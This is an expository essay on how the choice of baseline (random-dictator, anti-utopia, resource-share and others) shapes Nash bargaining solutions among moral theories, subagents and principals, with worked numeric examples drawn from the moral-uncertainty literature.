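# Random-dictator, inaction and status-quo baselines in bargaining between moral theories, subagents and principals

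## Why a bargain needs a baseline

Bargaining theory is the part of game theory that studies how parties with partly conflicting interests can agree on a joint course of action. Every bargaining problem includes the agreements open to the parties and the outcome that follows if they do not agree. That outcome is the baseline, which the field calls the disagreement point. Philosophers and computer scientists have also applied the theory to conflicts that people wouldn't ordinarily call negotiations, such as the conflict between two moral theories in one undecided person's mind. In these cases it is often unclear what the baseline should be, and the choice can matter as much as how much weight each party has.

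### Moral theories, subagents and principals

A moral theory becomes a party to a bargain when someone has to act without knowing which theory is true. In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) describe Jane, who intends to give away her fortune. One theory implies that she should pay for deworming pills for distant children, the other that she should support local soup kitchens, and she can't tell which is right. Her credence in each theory, meaning the probability she gives it, is that theory's weight in the bargain.

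A subagent is a part of an agent, modelled as having its own preferences. The blog post *Respecting your local preferences* describes an agent with two such parts. One, with weight 1/3, wants to play a video game, and the other, with weight 2/3, wants to save the world. Because the world-saving part has more weight, it first proposes to take all the time. That proposal fails, and the two parts end up bargaining.

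Principals are people or groups on whose behalf a system acts. *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs, 2008) mentions a couple who disagree about whether to spend Sunday in the park or at the cinema. If they ask an assistant to decide on behalf of both, they become its principals. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) studies the general case, an agent that decides for two or more principals with different utility functions.

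### What bargaining competes with

A couple who disagree will bargain anyway. For moral theories the idea needs more of a defence, because there are simpler proposals.

The most popular approach is to maximise expected choiceworthiness, which means scoring each option by each theory, averaging the scores weighted by credence, and choosing the option with the highest average. Kaczmarek and colleagues apply this to Jane, who is dividing her money between deworming and soup kitchens. Suppose she has 60% credence in a theory on which a dollar for deworming is five times as choiceworthy as a dollar for soup kitchens, and 40% credence in a theory on which the ratio is reversed. If the less choiceworthy dollar scores 1 on each theory, giving d percent of her money to deworming has an expected score of 260 + 0.8d. This rises with d, so she should give everything to deworming, despite her 40% credence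 in the theory that favours soup kitchens. Some people find that unattractive and some don't. The deeper worry is that the average only makes sense if units of choiceworthiness can be compared across theories, and it is hard to see how to compare them when one theory only permits and forbids and the other only ranks outcomes as better or worse.

Where an exchange rate does exist, a theory with tiny credence can determine what an agent does. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, imagine a woman who is almost sure that insects are not sentient. She has read that about 10^19 are alive at any time, so she devotes almost all her time and money to a project she thinks is almost certainly worthless. Philosophers call this fanaticism, though they disagree about whether it is a mistake.

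The other standard proposal is to follow one's favourite theory, meaning the one in which one has the highest credence. This needs no exchange rate, but it ignores how much is at stake. If one has 51% credence in a theory on which option A is slightly better than option B, and 49% in a theory on which A is a disaster, the proposal still recommends A. Its recommendations also depend on how one counts theories. Someone with 40% credence in utilitarianism and 35% in a theory of rights should follow utilitarianism if it counts as one theory, but should follow the theory of rights if her 40% is divided equally between two versions of utilitarianism that count separately.

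In 2009 the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested a third route, an imaginary parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its credence, and the delegates bargain and vote. Greaves points out in *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty* that this suggestion does not specify the procedures. She and Cotton-Barratt dropped the voting and made the bargaining precise with a formula from 1950.

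### The bargaining problem and the Nash solution

The formula comes from Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950) and starts from cardinal utilities, which are numbers that express both which of two things a party prefers and how strongly. The strength comes from choices between lotteries. For example, if a man's utility is 0 for a Buick and 1 for a Cadillac, his utility for a coin toss between them is 0.5. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature, and the method does not compare one party's unit with another's.

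The parties choose from a set of available options, which includes every lottery over those options. A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and none worse off, and the Pareto frontier is the set of options that allow no such improvement. Nearly everyone in this literature agrees that the result should lie on the frontier, but the frontier usually contains many points. Critch and Russell cite a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi that a Pareto-optimal policy maximises some fixed weighted sum of the principals' utilities if the principals share the same beliefs about what each policy would lead to. The principals would still argue about which weights to use.

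Nash's answer was to measure each party's gain over the baseline and to maximise the product of the gains. With unequal weights, each gain is first raised to the power of the party's weight. Write u₁(x) for the utility of option x to party 1, d₁ for that party's utility at the baseline and p₁ for its weight, and likewise for the others, with the weights adding up to 1. The weighted Nash solution is then the option x that maximises

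(u₁(x) − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂(x) − d₂)^p₂ × … × (uₙ(x) − dₙ)^pₙ

among the options that leave no party below its baseline. In the video-game case, if each part cares only about its own share of the time and gets none if they disagree, the product is t^(2/3) × (1 − t)^(1/3), where t is the share spent on saving the world. It peaks at t = 2/3.

The rule uses a product because Nash showed that, with equal weights, no other rule meets four conditions he set for a fair bargain. The result must lie on the Pareto frontier, and parties in identical positions must come out equal. The result must also stay the same if a party's utilities are rescaled or if options the rule would not have picked are removed.

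The proof begins by rescaling the utilities so that the baseline is (0, 0) and the point with the largest product is (1, 1). No available point can then have utilities that add up to more than 2, because some lottery between that point and (1, 1) would have a product above 1. So all the options fit inside a square that is symmetric between the parties and has (1, 1) in the middle of one side. If the whole square were available, symmetry and the Pareto condition would leave only (1, 1), and removing the unavailable parts must not change that. Kıbrıs notes that the weighted versions satisfy every condition except symmetry.

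The formula has two advantages for moral uncertainty. First, it needs no exchange rate between theories, because multiplying one theory's utilities by ten multiplies every product by the same number, which doesn't change which option wins. Second, counting one theory as two identical theories and splitting its weight between them doesn't change the result, because a gain raised to the power 0.2, multiplied by itself, equals that gain raised to the power 0.4.

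It remains unsettled whether this is enough to make bargaining better than its rivals. The 2019 draft of *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* ended with a tentative preference for expected choiceworthiness. In the published version, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2024) call it an open question whether bargaining is better or worse than one form of expected choiceworthiness that sets the exchange rate between theories by structural features, such as how widely each theory's scores are spread.

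### What moving the baseline does

In an example adapted from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, two parties with equal weights face three options. Option A has utilities (1, 0), the best for party 1 and the worst for party 2. Option B is the reverse, (0, 1). Option C is a compromise at (0.7, 0.7). The Pareto frontier consists of two straight lines, from A to C and from C to B, and the points between the options are lotteries.

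Let the baseline be (0, 0). With equal weights, we can compare options by the product of the gains, since taking square roots does not change their order. C gives 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. A lottery that yields C with probability s and A otherwise has utilities (1 − 0.3s, 0.7s). The product (1 − 0.3s) × 0.7s rises until s reaches 1, when the lottery always yields C. The same is true of lotteries between B and C, so the Nash solution is C. Any weight for party 1 between 0.3 and 0.7 also gives C.

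Now suppose that failure to agree would leave party 1 with 0.6 and party 2 still with 0. The options are the same as before. On the line from A to C the product of the gains is now

(1 − 0.3s − 0.6) × 0.7s = 0.28s − 0.21s²

which is largest where 0.28 = 0.42s, at s = 2/3. The Nash solution is therefore a lottery with a two-thirds chance of C and a one-third chance of A, worth about (0.80, 0.47). Its product is about 0.093, against 0.07 for C.

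The higher baseline has two separate effects. First, it rules out every agreement that leaves party 1 below 0.6. This removes B and six-sevenths of the line from B to C, and lowers the most that party 2 could get from any agreement from 1 to about 0.74. Second, the solution moves away from C, even though C still gives both parties more than the baseline does.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe the other effect in terms of bargaining position. The party that gains little from agreement, compared with failure, is in the stronger position. This is because the product of the two gains depends on their percentage changes. Moving a tenth of the way from C towards A, to (0.73, 0.63), cuts party 2's gain by 10%. Measured from zero, party 1's gain rises from 0.7 to 0.73, about 4%, so the move lowers the product. Measured from 0.6, it rises from 0.1 to 0.13, which is 30%, so the move raises the product.

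To reach the same outcome, (0.80, 0.47), from a baseline of (0, 0), party 1 would need a weight of 0.8 and party 2 a weight of 0.2. So someone with equal credence in two moral theories who uses the baseline (0.6, 0) makes the same choice here as someone who is 80% sure of the first theory and uses (0, 0).

Larger shifts in the baseline can override the weights. Suppose that a person has 99% credence in one theory and 1% in another, that only two options exist, and that each theory gives its preferred option 1 and the other option 0. With a baseline of (0, 0), the Nash solution is a lottery that gives the 1% theory's option a probability of 1%. With a baseline of (−100, 0), where failure to agree would be a catastrophe according to the 99% theory and no loss according to the other, the Nash solution is the 1% theory's option for certain. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt derive the general condition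 under which this happens, which is why they call the Nash approach more resistant to fanaticism rather than immune to it.

The baseline also affects the outcome in solutions that don't multiply the parties' gains. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) lists two besides Nash's. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of the largest gain it could get, and the egalitarian solution makes the smallest gain as large as possible. From (0, 0), both also lead to C. From (0.6, 0), both move further towards A than the Nash solution does, the first to about (0.82, 0.41) and the second to about (0.88, 0.28).

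### A fact between people, a choice between theories

When people bargain, we can usually find out what the baseline is. In Nash's own example, Bill and Jack can barter but have no money. If they don't trade, each keeps his own goods. In the solution, Bill gives Jack everything except a box, and Jack gives Bill everything except a hat. This leaves Bill 12 units and Jack 5 units better off than no trade, each on his own scale. In Kıbrıs's example, a country joining the European Union negotiates the tariff it will charge on European goods. If the talks fail, the old tariff stays and the country does not join. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) states the general rule that when a group fails to agree, each individual resorts to an outside option.

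In such cases the baseline matters because, as Kıbrıs points out, an agreement needs everyone's consent, while any one party can bring about the baseline by refusing. Nobody can bargain Jack down to less than he has, because he can refuse and keep his pen.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt observe that talk of Jane's theories "bargaining" is only a metaphor, and that there is no obvious fact about what would happen if they failed to agree. Jane will do something with her money, but what she would do while undecided need not bear on what she should do. On their view, one simply has to choose a baseline with which the method gives satisfactory advice. Greaves stipulates a lottery weighted by credence in her slides, the joint paper leaves the choice as open as it can, and Kaczmarek and colleagues use a division of the agent's resources, which the joint paper does not discuss.

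Principals may or may not have outside options in the ordinary sense. Two people who share an assistant have them if each can withdraw. If they can't withdraw, somebody has to decide what the system does when they disagree. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, a paper on reinforcement learning (training by reward), describes the baseline as a fallback for each agent that "a designer must specify and usually leaves implicit".

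When the facts do not settle the baseline, three candidates have the strongest claim. The random-dictator baseline is a lottery that picks one party, with probability equal to its weight, and carries out that party's favourite option. The inaction baseline is what follows if the agent or system does nothing. The status-quo baseline is the present state of affairs, kept as it is. The term "status quo" can be confusing, because older work, such as Roth's *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem* (1977), uses it for any disagreement point.

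Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also consider the anti-utopia point, where each party gets its own worst available utility. With options A, B and C, this point is (0, 0), because A is worst for party 2 and B is worst for party 1. No option or lottery gives both parties 0.

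## The random-dictator baseline

Unlike the anti-utopia point, the random-dictator baseline is always something the agent could bring about, because it is a lottery over options that are actually available. To find it, take each party's favourite option, look up what that option is worth to everyone, and average the results using the parties' weights. If aⱼ is party j's favourite, party i's baseline utility is

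dᵢ = p₁uᵢ(a₁) + p₂uᵢ(a₂) + … + pₙuᵢ(aₙ)

So a party's baseline depends on what the other parties' favourites are worth to it, as well as on its own.

Return to options A (1, 0), B (0, 1) and C (0.7, 0.7), and give party 1 a weight of 0.25 and party 2 a weight of 0.75. Party 1's favourite is A and party 2's is B, so the baseline is 0.25 × (1, 0) + 0.75 × (0, 1) = (0.25, 0.75). This excludes the compromise C, because party 2 would get only 0.7 from it. It also excludes every lottery between A and C. That leaves lotteries between C and B. If s is the probability of C, such a lottery is worth (0.7s, 1 − 0.3s), and the Nash solution maximises

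(0.7s − 0.25)^0.25 × (0.25 − 0.3s)^0.75

The maximum is at s = 10/21, or about 0.48, where the parties get about (0.33, 0.86). With the same weights and a baseline of (0, 0), the maximum would be at s = 5/6, where they would get about (0.58, 0.75).

The change of baseline also narrows the range of party 1's weight for which C is the solution, from between 0.3 and 0.7 to between about 0.44 and 0.56.

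### The parliament behind the lottery

The lottery entered the study of moral uncertainty as a way to make majorities negotiate. In an ordinary parliament, a theory with 51% of the delegates wins every vote, so its delegates have no reason to offer the others anything. *Moral uncertainty* (Bostrom 2009) therefore has the delegates negotiate as if votes were settled by lot, so that an option with 30% of the votes would have a 30% chance of winning. Unknown to the delegates, the parliament always takes the option with the most votes, which avoids the drawbacks of randomising. Bostrom's example is a person with 90% credence in egoism and 10% in total utilitarianism, the view that one should maximise total happiness. She might give part of her income to research on existential risks (threats to humanity's long-term future) and otherwise live selfishly.

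*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) specifies the procedure, called proportional chances voting. Each delegate has one vote on each motion. Before voting, delegates can trade votes between motions, propose new options and agree to back a compromise. Any option that receives votes has some chance of winning, so even a large majority gains by persuading a few delegates not to vote for something it abhors.

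Newberry and Ord's main example is Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She has 40% credence in a theory on which only human welfare counts, which favours the pie because she would enjoy it most. She has 30% in a theory that also counts vertebrates, which favours the linguine, 10% in a theory that counts all animals, which favours the curry, and 20% in a theory that forbids pork but permits the other two dishes. Following her favourite theory would mean eating the pie. Choosing the dish most likely to be permissible would mean eating the linguine, which has a 50% chance of being permissible. Newberry and Ord expect the parliament to choose the curry, since most delegates strongly oppose the pie, some strongly oppose the clams, and nobody strongly opposes the lentils. That seems plausible, but it is a judgement about how the delegates would negotiate,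 and as they acknowledge, the example doesn't contain enough detail to calculate the outcome.

Newberry and Ord avoid the name "random dictator" for their lottery because it suggests that one voter gets their way entirely, whereas the winning vote in their parliament may be for a compromise. The objection is fair when bargaining succeeds. But if the delegates strike no deals, each votes for its own favourite, and the lottery they imagine is exactly the random-dictator lottery. The delegates compare every proposed deal with that lottery. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt made this implicit fallback explicit by listing the "random dictator point" among the possible baselines for the Nash solution, and their version doesn't require deceiving anyone.

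### Imagined and real lotteries

The deception in the parliamentary model can make a party lose its guaranteed share. Suppose 100 delegates, 25 for party 1 and 75 for party 2, negotiate over options A, B and C and reach roughly the Nash solution. Party 1's 25 delegates give up A and vote for C, along with 23 of party 2's delegates, and the remaining 52 vote for B. The delegates expect C to have a 48% chance of winning, but the parliament picks B because it has the most votes, and party 1 gets 0. With no deal and a real lottery, party 1 would have expected 0.25.

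Newberry and Ord prefer the hidden majority vote because a real lottery could select an option that almost everyone opposes. The Nash approach can't fully avoid this risk. Parties who agree never hold the baseline lottery, but they may agree on another lottery. In the example, an agent who follows the solution has to draw lots between C and B. Kaczmarek and colleagues avoid drawing lots by dividing resources instead.

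The hidden vote also produces cycles. Newberry and Ord describe three theories, each with a third of the credence. The first ranks three options X, Y, Z, the second ranks them Y, Z, X, and the third Z, X, Y. The parliament chooses X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X, each by two votes to one. Someone who consults it on one pair at a time could end up back at the option they started with. With a real lottery, the majority's choice in each pair would have a two-thirds chance of winning instead of being certain to win, which weakens the cycle without removing it.

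### When there are only two options

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's Proposition 1 concerns a choice between two options on which two theories disagree. If the baseline is the anti-utopia point, the Nash solution is the random-dictator point.

To prove this, we rescale each party's utilities so that its preferred option is worth 1 and the other 0, which makes the baseline (0, 0). A lottery that gives party 1's option a probability of λ is then worth λ to party 1 and 1 − λ to party 2, so the quantity to maximise is λ^p₁ × (1 − λ)^p₂. Its logarithm is p₁ log λ + p₂ log(1 − λ), which is greatest where p₁/λ = p₂/(1 − λ). The weights add up to 1, so λ = p₁, as in the video-game case.

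The answer is the same if the baseline is the random-dictator point. With only two options, the lottery is already on the Pareto frontier, so no agreement can make both parties better off. The two baselines therefore lead to different choices only when the parties can bargain over a third option, such as C.

With equal weights, this result does not depend much on Nash's formula. Rachmilevitch, in *Bridging the Gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions*, considers all solutions that treat the parties symmetrically, ignore changes of scale and never result in an outcome when another available one is better for everyone. When the available outcomes form a triangle, as two options and the anti-utopia point do, every such solution leaves both parties at least as well off as a coin toss between their favourites. The coin toss is on the frontier, so these solutions all give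 the same result as the coin toss.

The result isn't always attractive. Greaves considers someone with 90% credence that eating meat is permissible and slightly better than abstaining, and 10% credence that it is seriously wrong. Under the Nash approach, this person should hold a lottery with a 90% chance of eating meat. The size of the possible wrong makes no difference, because there is only one comparison between options, so the theories have nothing to trade. Maximising expected choiceworthiness would probably require abstaining. Anyone who thinks the stakes should matter even in a single yes-or-no choice will count this against both baselines.

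### The case for the lottery

Four properties of the random-dictator baseline speak in its favour.

The random-dictator baseline is always achievable, because the agent could hold the lottery. At least one outcome therefore leaves nobody below the baseline, and the baseline describes something that could happen if the parties didn't agree. How much this matters depends on how literally one takes the bargaining. If it is only a metaphor, an impossible baseline such as (0, 0) in the running example does no harm to the calculation.

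The random-dictator baseline also depends only on the options, the utilities and the weights. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt contrast this with baselines they call exogenous, such as doing nothing or doing whatever is best on non-moral grounds. Leaving out facts from outside the decision is an advantage for moral theories such as Jane's, but it can be a mistake for principals. If party 1 is a person who could walk away and get 0.6 on her own, a calculation that gives her 0.33 leaves out that option, which she will certainly bring up.

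The lottery doesn't require comparing utilities between theories either, since rescaling a theory's utilities does not change its favourite. Even a theory that only ranks options can supply a favourite, though the Nash solution still needs cardinal utilities for the bargaining that follows. The anti-utopia point also requires neither comparisons between theories nor outside facts, so the lottery's lack of these requirements is no reason to choose it over the anti-utopia point.

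The distinctive claim for the lottery is that it guarantees each party its weighted share of control. A theory with 25% credence never does worse than it would if it had a 25% chance of deciding alone and each other theory had a chance equal to its own credence. This fits the idea that a theory with a 25% chance of being true should have 25% of the say.

But a share of control doesn't limit how badly things can go. If the 75% theory's favourite option is a disaster according to the 25% theory, the 25% theory's baseline is a 75% chance of disaster. Any agreement even slightly better than that counts as acceptable. This is especially troubling when one party wants the disaster because the other would suffer from it.

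### Midpoint domination

Bargaining theorists had already used a lottery over dictators, not as a baseline but as a test of solutions called midpoint domination. In *Asymmetric Nash Bargaining Solutions* (2012), Anbarci and Sun credit the test to Sobel's *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem* (1981), a study of bargainers who choose which utilities to report.

Given a baseline, each party picks the agreement it likes best among those that leave everyone else at or above that baseline. The midpoint is an equal lottery over these agreements, and a solution passes the test if it always leaves every party at least as well off as the midpoint does. Unlike the dictators in the random-dictator baseline, these parties can't push anyone below the given baseline. With A, B, C and a baseline of (0, 0), this restriction makes no difference.

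de Clippel (2004), in *An Axiomatization of the Nash Bargaining Solution*, reports a theorem that Hervé Moulin proved in 1983. With equal weights, the Nash solution is the only rule that always picks a single outcome, passes the test, and gives the same result when options it would not have picked are removed. De Clippel's own theorem replaces this last condition with another one, that moving the baseline part of the way towards the agreed outcome should not change the outcome. With more than two parties, his theorem also requires the frontier to have no corners.

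Anbarci and Sun extend Moulin's result to unequal weights by giving each dictator a probability equal to that party's weight. The weighted Nash solution passes this version of the test from any baseline. To see why, suppose we divide each party's gain under some other agreement by its gain under the Nash solution. The weighted average of these ratios can't exceed 1, because otherwise a small move towards the other agreement would raise the product. Now suppose a party has weight 0.25 and the other agreement is the best one for that party among those that leave nobody below the baseline. None of the ratios is negative, so 0.25 times this party's ratio is at most 1, which means the Nash solution gives the party at least a quarter of its gain under that agreement.

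The running example also shows why only the weighted Nash solution will do. From (0, 0), that solution is (0.58, 0.75). If we extend the line from B through C until party 2 gets nothing, at about (2.33, 0), and treat everything under it as available, the weighted lottery over favourites becomes 0.25 × (2.33, 0) + 0.75 × (0, 1) = (0.58, 0.75). This point is on the extended line, so it is the only outcome that passes the test. Removing the added options must not change the result, so the same point must be the solution to the original problem.

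A bargain that starts from (0, 0) already gives each party at least what the lottery would. Party 1 gets 0.58 instead of 0.25, and party 2 gets exactly 0.75 either way. With two parties, this holds whenever we compute the anti-utopia point from the Pareto frontier alone, because each party's worst outcome on the frontier is the other party's favourite. In these cases we don't need the random-dictator baseline to secure each party's share of control, which weakens the case for using it.

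The guarantee can fail when one party's favourite is also good for another party. De Clippel gives a case with equal weights, a baseline of (0, 0), and options worth (2, 0) and (1, 1). Party 1's favourite is (2, 0) and party 2's is (1, 1), so an equal lottery between them is worth (1.5, 0.5). The Nash solution is (1, 1), which is worse for party 1 than the lottery. Computing the anti-utopia point from the frontier alone changes the baseline to (1, 0), and the Nash solution then matches the lottery's (1.5, 0.5).

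That remedy does not always work with three parties. Suppose three equally weighted parties value the options at (2, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), so the third party cares only about the third option. The lottery over favourites gives party 1 a utility of 1. The anti-utopia point is (0, 0, 0) even when it is computed only over the frontier. The Nash solution from that point never uses party 1's favourite and gives party 1 only 2/3, which is less than the random-dictator baseline would guarantee.

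Karos and Rachmilevitch (2025), in *Axiomatic bargaining theory*, come closer to treating the lottery as a starting point. They list midpoint domination among five "classical and uncontroversial" conditions, which together single out a rule that gives each party its midpoint and divides the remainder equally. This rule is attractive for people whose utilities share a common unit, but applying it to moral theories requires the exchange rate they lack, because an equal division of the remainder depends on the units in which each party's utility is measured.

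### Weights that count twice

Under the random-dictator baseline, a party's weight affects the result in two places. It sets the probability that the party is the dictator, and it is also the exponent on the party's gain in the Nash formula. Here is what each use of the weights does in the running example:

| Where the weights 0.25 and 0.75 enter | Party 1 | Party 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere: baseline (0, 0), equal exponents | 0.70 | 0.70 |
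| Exponents only: baseline (0, 0) | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Baseline only: equal exponents | 0.42 | 0.82 |
| Baseline and exponents | 0.33 | 0.86 |

Party 1 would need a weight of only 1/7, or about 0.14, to get the last result from a baseline of (0, 0). Smaller parties lose proportionally more. At a weight of 0.1, party 1 gets 0.23 from (0, 0) and 0.11 from the random-dictator baseline, barely more than the 0.1 it would get from the lottery.

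The credences first divide control if there is no agreement, and then divide the gains from agreeing. These are different jobs, so using the credences for both isn't double counting, even though someone with 25% credence in a theory might reasonably complain that it has been discounted twice.

With the lottery as the baseline, party 1 could get at most 0.58 from any agreement and party 2 at most 0.89. The solution moves party 1 a quarter of the way from 0.25 to 0.58, and party 2 three-quarters of the way from 0.75 to 0.89. In effect, the parties hold a second lottery, with the same weights, over the gains remaining after the first. De Clippel mentions an older procedure, the discrete Raiffa solution, that works like this with equal weights. It treats the midpoint as a partial agreement and repeats the lottery until it reaches the frontier. A weighted version reaches (0.33, 0.86) in two rounds.

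Measured against the lottery, the bargain from (0, 0) is the more lopsided of the two, giving party 1 all of the improvement it could get and party 2 none. That bargain may or may not treat a minority theory better, but it is hardly a neutral standard for concluding that the other baseline double counts.

Using the weights only in the baseline or only in the exponents makes the result depend on how one counts theories. One argument for using them only in the baseline, with equal exponents, is that both parties must consent before they leave the baseline, which already reflects their weights. But splitting party 2 into two identical theories with weights of 0.375 each leaves the baseline unchanged and makes party 2's gain appear twice in the product, which moves the solution from (0.42, 0.82) to about (0.36, 0.85). Using the weights only in the exponents and giving each dictator an equal chance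 has the same defect, because splitting party 2 raises its chance in the lottery from 1/2 to 2/3.

With the weights in both places, splitting a theory changes nothing, which seems a good enough reason to use them twice. But a theory's credence then no longer measures its overall influence on the result, so someone who wants a minority theory to have more influence should reconsider the baseline before adjusting the credences.

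### Parties with several favourites

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt note that the random-dictator point is undefined when a theory has two or more equally good favourites, unless every other theory is also indifferent between them. They set the problem aside, but it arises easily. In Kira's case, the theory that forbids pork permits both the linguine and the curry, so its 20% could go to either dish. If it all goes to the linguine, the lottery gives pie, linguine and curry chances of 40%, 50% and 10%. If it all goes to the curry, the chances are 40%, 30% and 30%. The difference matters under the theory that counts all animals, because of the clams.

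The obvious fix is to divide the 20% equally between the tied dishes, which gives 40%, 40% and 20%. But these probabilities depend on how one counts options. If the menu listed two lentil curries that every theory ranked equally, the no-pork theory would divide its 20% three ways. The chance of linguine would fall from 40% to about 37%, even though nothing morally important had changed.

A better repair is to let the other theories break the tie. If the lottery selects the no-pork theory, a second draw picks one of the others, with probability proportional to its weight, and that theory chooses between the tied dishes. The human-welfare and vertebrate theories would choose the linguine, and the theory that counts all animals would choose the curry. The no-pork theory's 20% therefore splits into 17.5 points for the linguine and 2.5 for the curry, and the final chances are 40% for the pork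 dish, 47.5% for the linguine and 12.5% for the curry. This is a weighted form of what economists call random serial dictatorship, and extra copies of a dish or a theory don't affect it.

The extreme case is a theory that values every option equally. Greaves points out that the Nash approach gives almost no guidance once an agent has any credence in such a theory. The theory gains nothing from any agreement, so the Nash product is zero whatever the agent does. In the lottery, the second draw passes the indifferent theory's chance to the others in proportion to their weights. The Nash formula needs a matching correction that drops the indifferent theory and rescales the remaining weights to sum to 1.

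Near-ties are harder to deal with than exact ties, because no tie-breaking rule applies to them. Add to A, B and C a fourth option, A′, worth (1, 0.6). Party 1 is indifferent between A and A′, so party 2 breaks the tie in favour of A′. The baseline is then (0.25, 0.90), which is on the frontier and is therefore also the solution. Now suppose that A is worth 1.001 to party 1 instead of 1. Party 1 would pick A as dictator, party 2's baseline would fall to 0.75, and the solution would jump to about (0.34, 0.86). A change of a thousandth in the value party 1 places on one option therefore raises party 1's result by more than a third, at party 2's expense.

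## Sharing resources instead of drawing lots

An agent can guarantee each party control of part of its resources, instead of giving each a chance of controlling all of them, as the random-dictator baseline does. Someone with 60% credence in one moral theory and 40% in another would spend 60% of her money as the first recommends and 40% as the second recommends. We can call this the resource-share baseline. Its value to a party depends on what the combined spending achieves, and can be higher or lower than the lottery's expected value to that party.

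### Shares as property

Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, divides a morally uncertain person into subagents, each fully committed to one theory, and gives each a share of her money and time equal to her credence in its theory. The subagents trade when they can agree on a deal. Otherwise, each spends its own share as it likes, which Plant calls splitting the pot. He thinks this explains why many people want to divide their giving when they are morally uncertain. Dividing resources this way also keeps unlikely theories from dominating her decisions. Someone with 10% credence in Peter Singer's view that people in rich countries ought to give away much of their wealth would give away roughly 10%, or a bit more.

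The economic reasoning comes from Lloyd's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, which compares moral uncertainty to scarcity. A donor with unlimited money could fund the charity each theory ranks highest and would not have to choose between them. Markets deal with scarcity by assigning property and letting owners trade. Lloyd therefore assigns each theory a share of the agent's resources in proportion to the agent's credence in it, and calls this the theory's fair share. Without a contract, each theory's share is spent on whatever that theory ranks highest.

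Kaczmarek and colleagues, who include Plant and Lloyd, keep these property rights. They start from the intuition that a theory's influence over someone's resources should match her credence in it, and they note that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy already divides its money among worldviews in roughly this way. In their version, Jane divides her fortune between deworming and soup kitchens in proportion to her credences, because no trade would benefit both theories.

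The three versions differ in how they choose among possible agreements. Plant relies on ordinary intuitions about bargaining. Kaczmarek and colleagues use the Nash solution with equal exponents, so credences affect the result only through the shares. Lloyd wants a rule that also covers theories whose attitudes to risk don't fit Nash's cardinal utilities, and tentatively adopts one he calls Position Maximin. The rule is limited to agreements on the Pareto frontier that leave nobody below the baseline. Each party scores an agreement by the fraction of these agreements that it likes no better than that one, and the rule selects the agreement whose lowest score is highest. If the agreements lie along a line from one party's favourite to the other's, the rule selects the midpoint.

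### A donor with credences of 0.6 and 0.4

Lloyd's main example is a donor with 60% credence in a theory that favours global health charities and 40% in one that favours fighting climate change for the sake of future generations. Suppose each theory values a donation by the fraction of the budget that goes to its favourite cause. A 60/40 split is then worth 0.6 to the health theory and 0.4 to the climate theory. A lottery with a 60% chance of giving everything to health and a 40% chance of giving everything to climate is worth the same to each theory.

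Now suppose the value to the health theory grows as the square root of the fraction spent on health. The split is worth √0.6, or about 0.77, to that theory, while the lottery is still worth 0.6, because it yields everything or nothing. The climate theory gets 0.4 either way, so the split is a Pareto improvement on the lottery.

The choice of baseline changes how the budget is split. From the resource-share baseline, neither theory can gain without the other losing, so the donor gives 60% to health. From the random-dictator baseline, 36% of the budget is enough to match the health theory's baseline utility, since √0.36 = 0.6, and the weighted Nash solution gives it about half. From the anti-utopia point, it gets 3/7, or about 43%.

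Lloyd sees no reason why a theory should get less money because it is averse to risk. That seems right if the square root describes an attitude to risk. But the same curve could describe a cause on which each extra dollar does less good than the last, and the Nash formula would give the same result. For such a cause, half the budget would achieve 71% of what the whole budget could, which is a better reason for the health theory to make concessions.

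The random-dictator baseline doesn't always favour the smaller theory. If value grows as the square root of money for both theories, the Nash solution from that baseline gives health about 65%, because the climate theory now has more to lose from a gamble.

If value grows as the square of money, perhaps because each project needs most of the budget to succeed, both theories do better under the lottery. The split is worth only 0.36 and 0.16 to them, so theories that started with shares would agree to the lottery instead. Lloyd rules this out by assuming that neither theory is risk-seeking.

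### The objection from splitting the pot

Where value is linear in money, every lottery that gives health 60% of the budget on average has the same utilities as the 60/40 split, so the Nash solution ranks dividing the money and gambling all of it equally. Lloyd reports that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find this feature of their own approach implausible, but he isn't sure that he agrees. If both theories value the two options equally, any reason to prefer the split must come from outside them.

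Another reply, under the property-rights approach, is that the donor already has the split. The two theories gain nothing from a contract, so each spends its share.

But they would lose nothing by agreeing to gamble either. Kaczmarek and colleagues discuss George, who has some credence in Singer's view but is confident in a common-sense theory that permits him either to give his savings to a malaria charity or to buy a car. The common-sense theory's representative is indifferent to giving its share to the charity, and Kaczmarek and colleagues count both uses of the money as appropriate. By the same reasoning, the donor may gamble, so the objection still applies.

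Slightly diminishing returns on either side would break the tie in favour of the split. The linear case can still matter in practice, because one person's donation is usually small compared with what a cause already receives. Kaczmarek and colleagues use this to justify a linear model in another example.

### When the shares cancel out

In that example, Jane is undecided between total utilitarianism, which favours a fertility charity, and anti-natalism, the view that creating people seriously wrongs them, which favours a contraception charity. Malaria nets have some value under both theories. If f, c and m are the fractions of her money that go to fertility, contraception and malaria nets, her donations are worth 10f − 10c + 3m under total utilitarianism and −10f + 10c + 3m under anti-natalism.

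With equal credences, the two shares cancel out and each theory gets 0. The Nash solution is to spend all the money on malaria nets, which gives each theory 3. So a theory's control over its own share doesn't guarantee that the share achieves anything, since another party's spending can undo its effect even without hostility.

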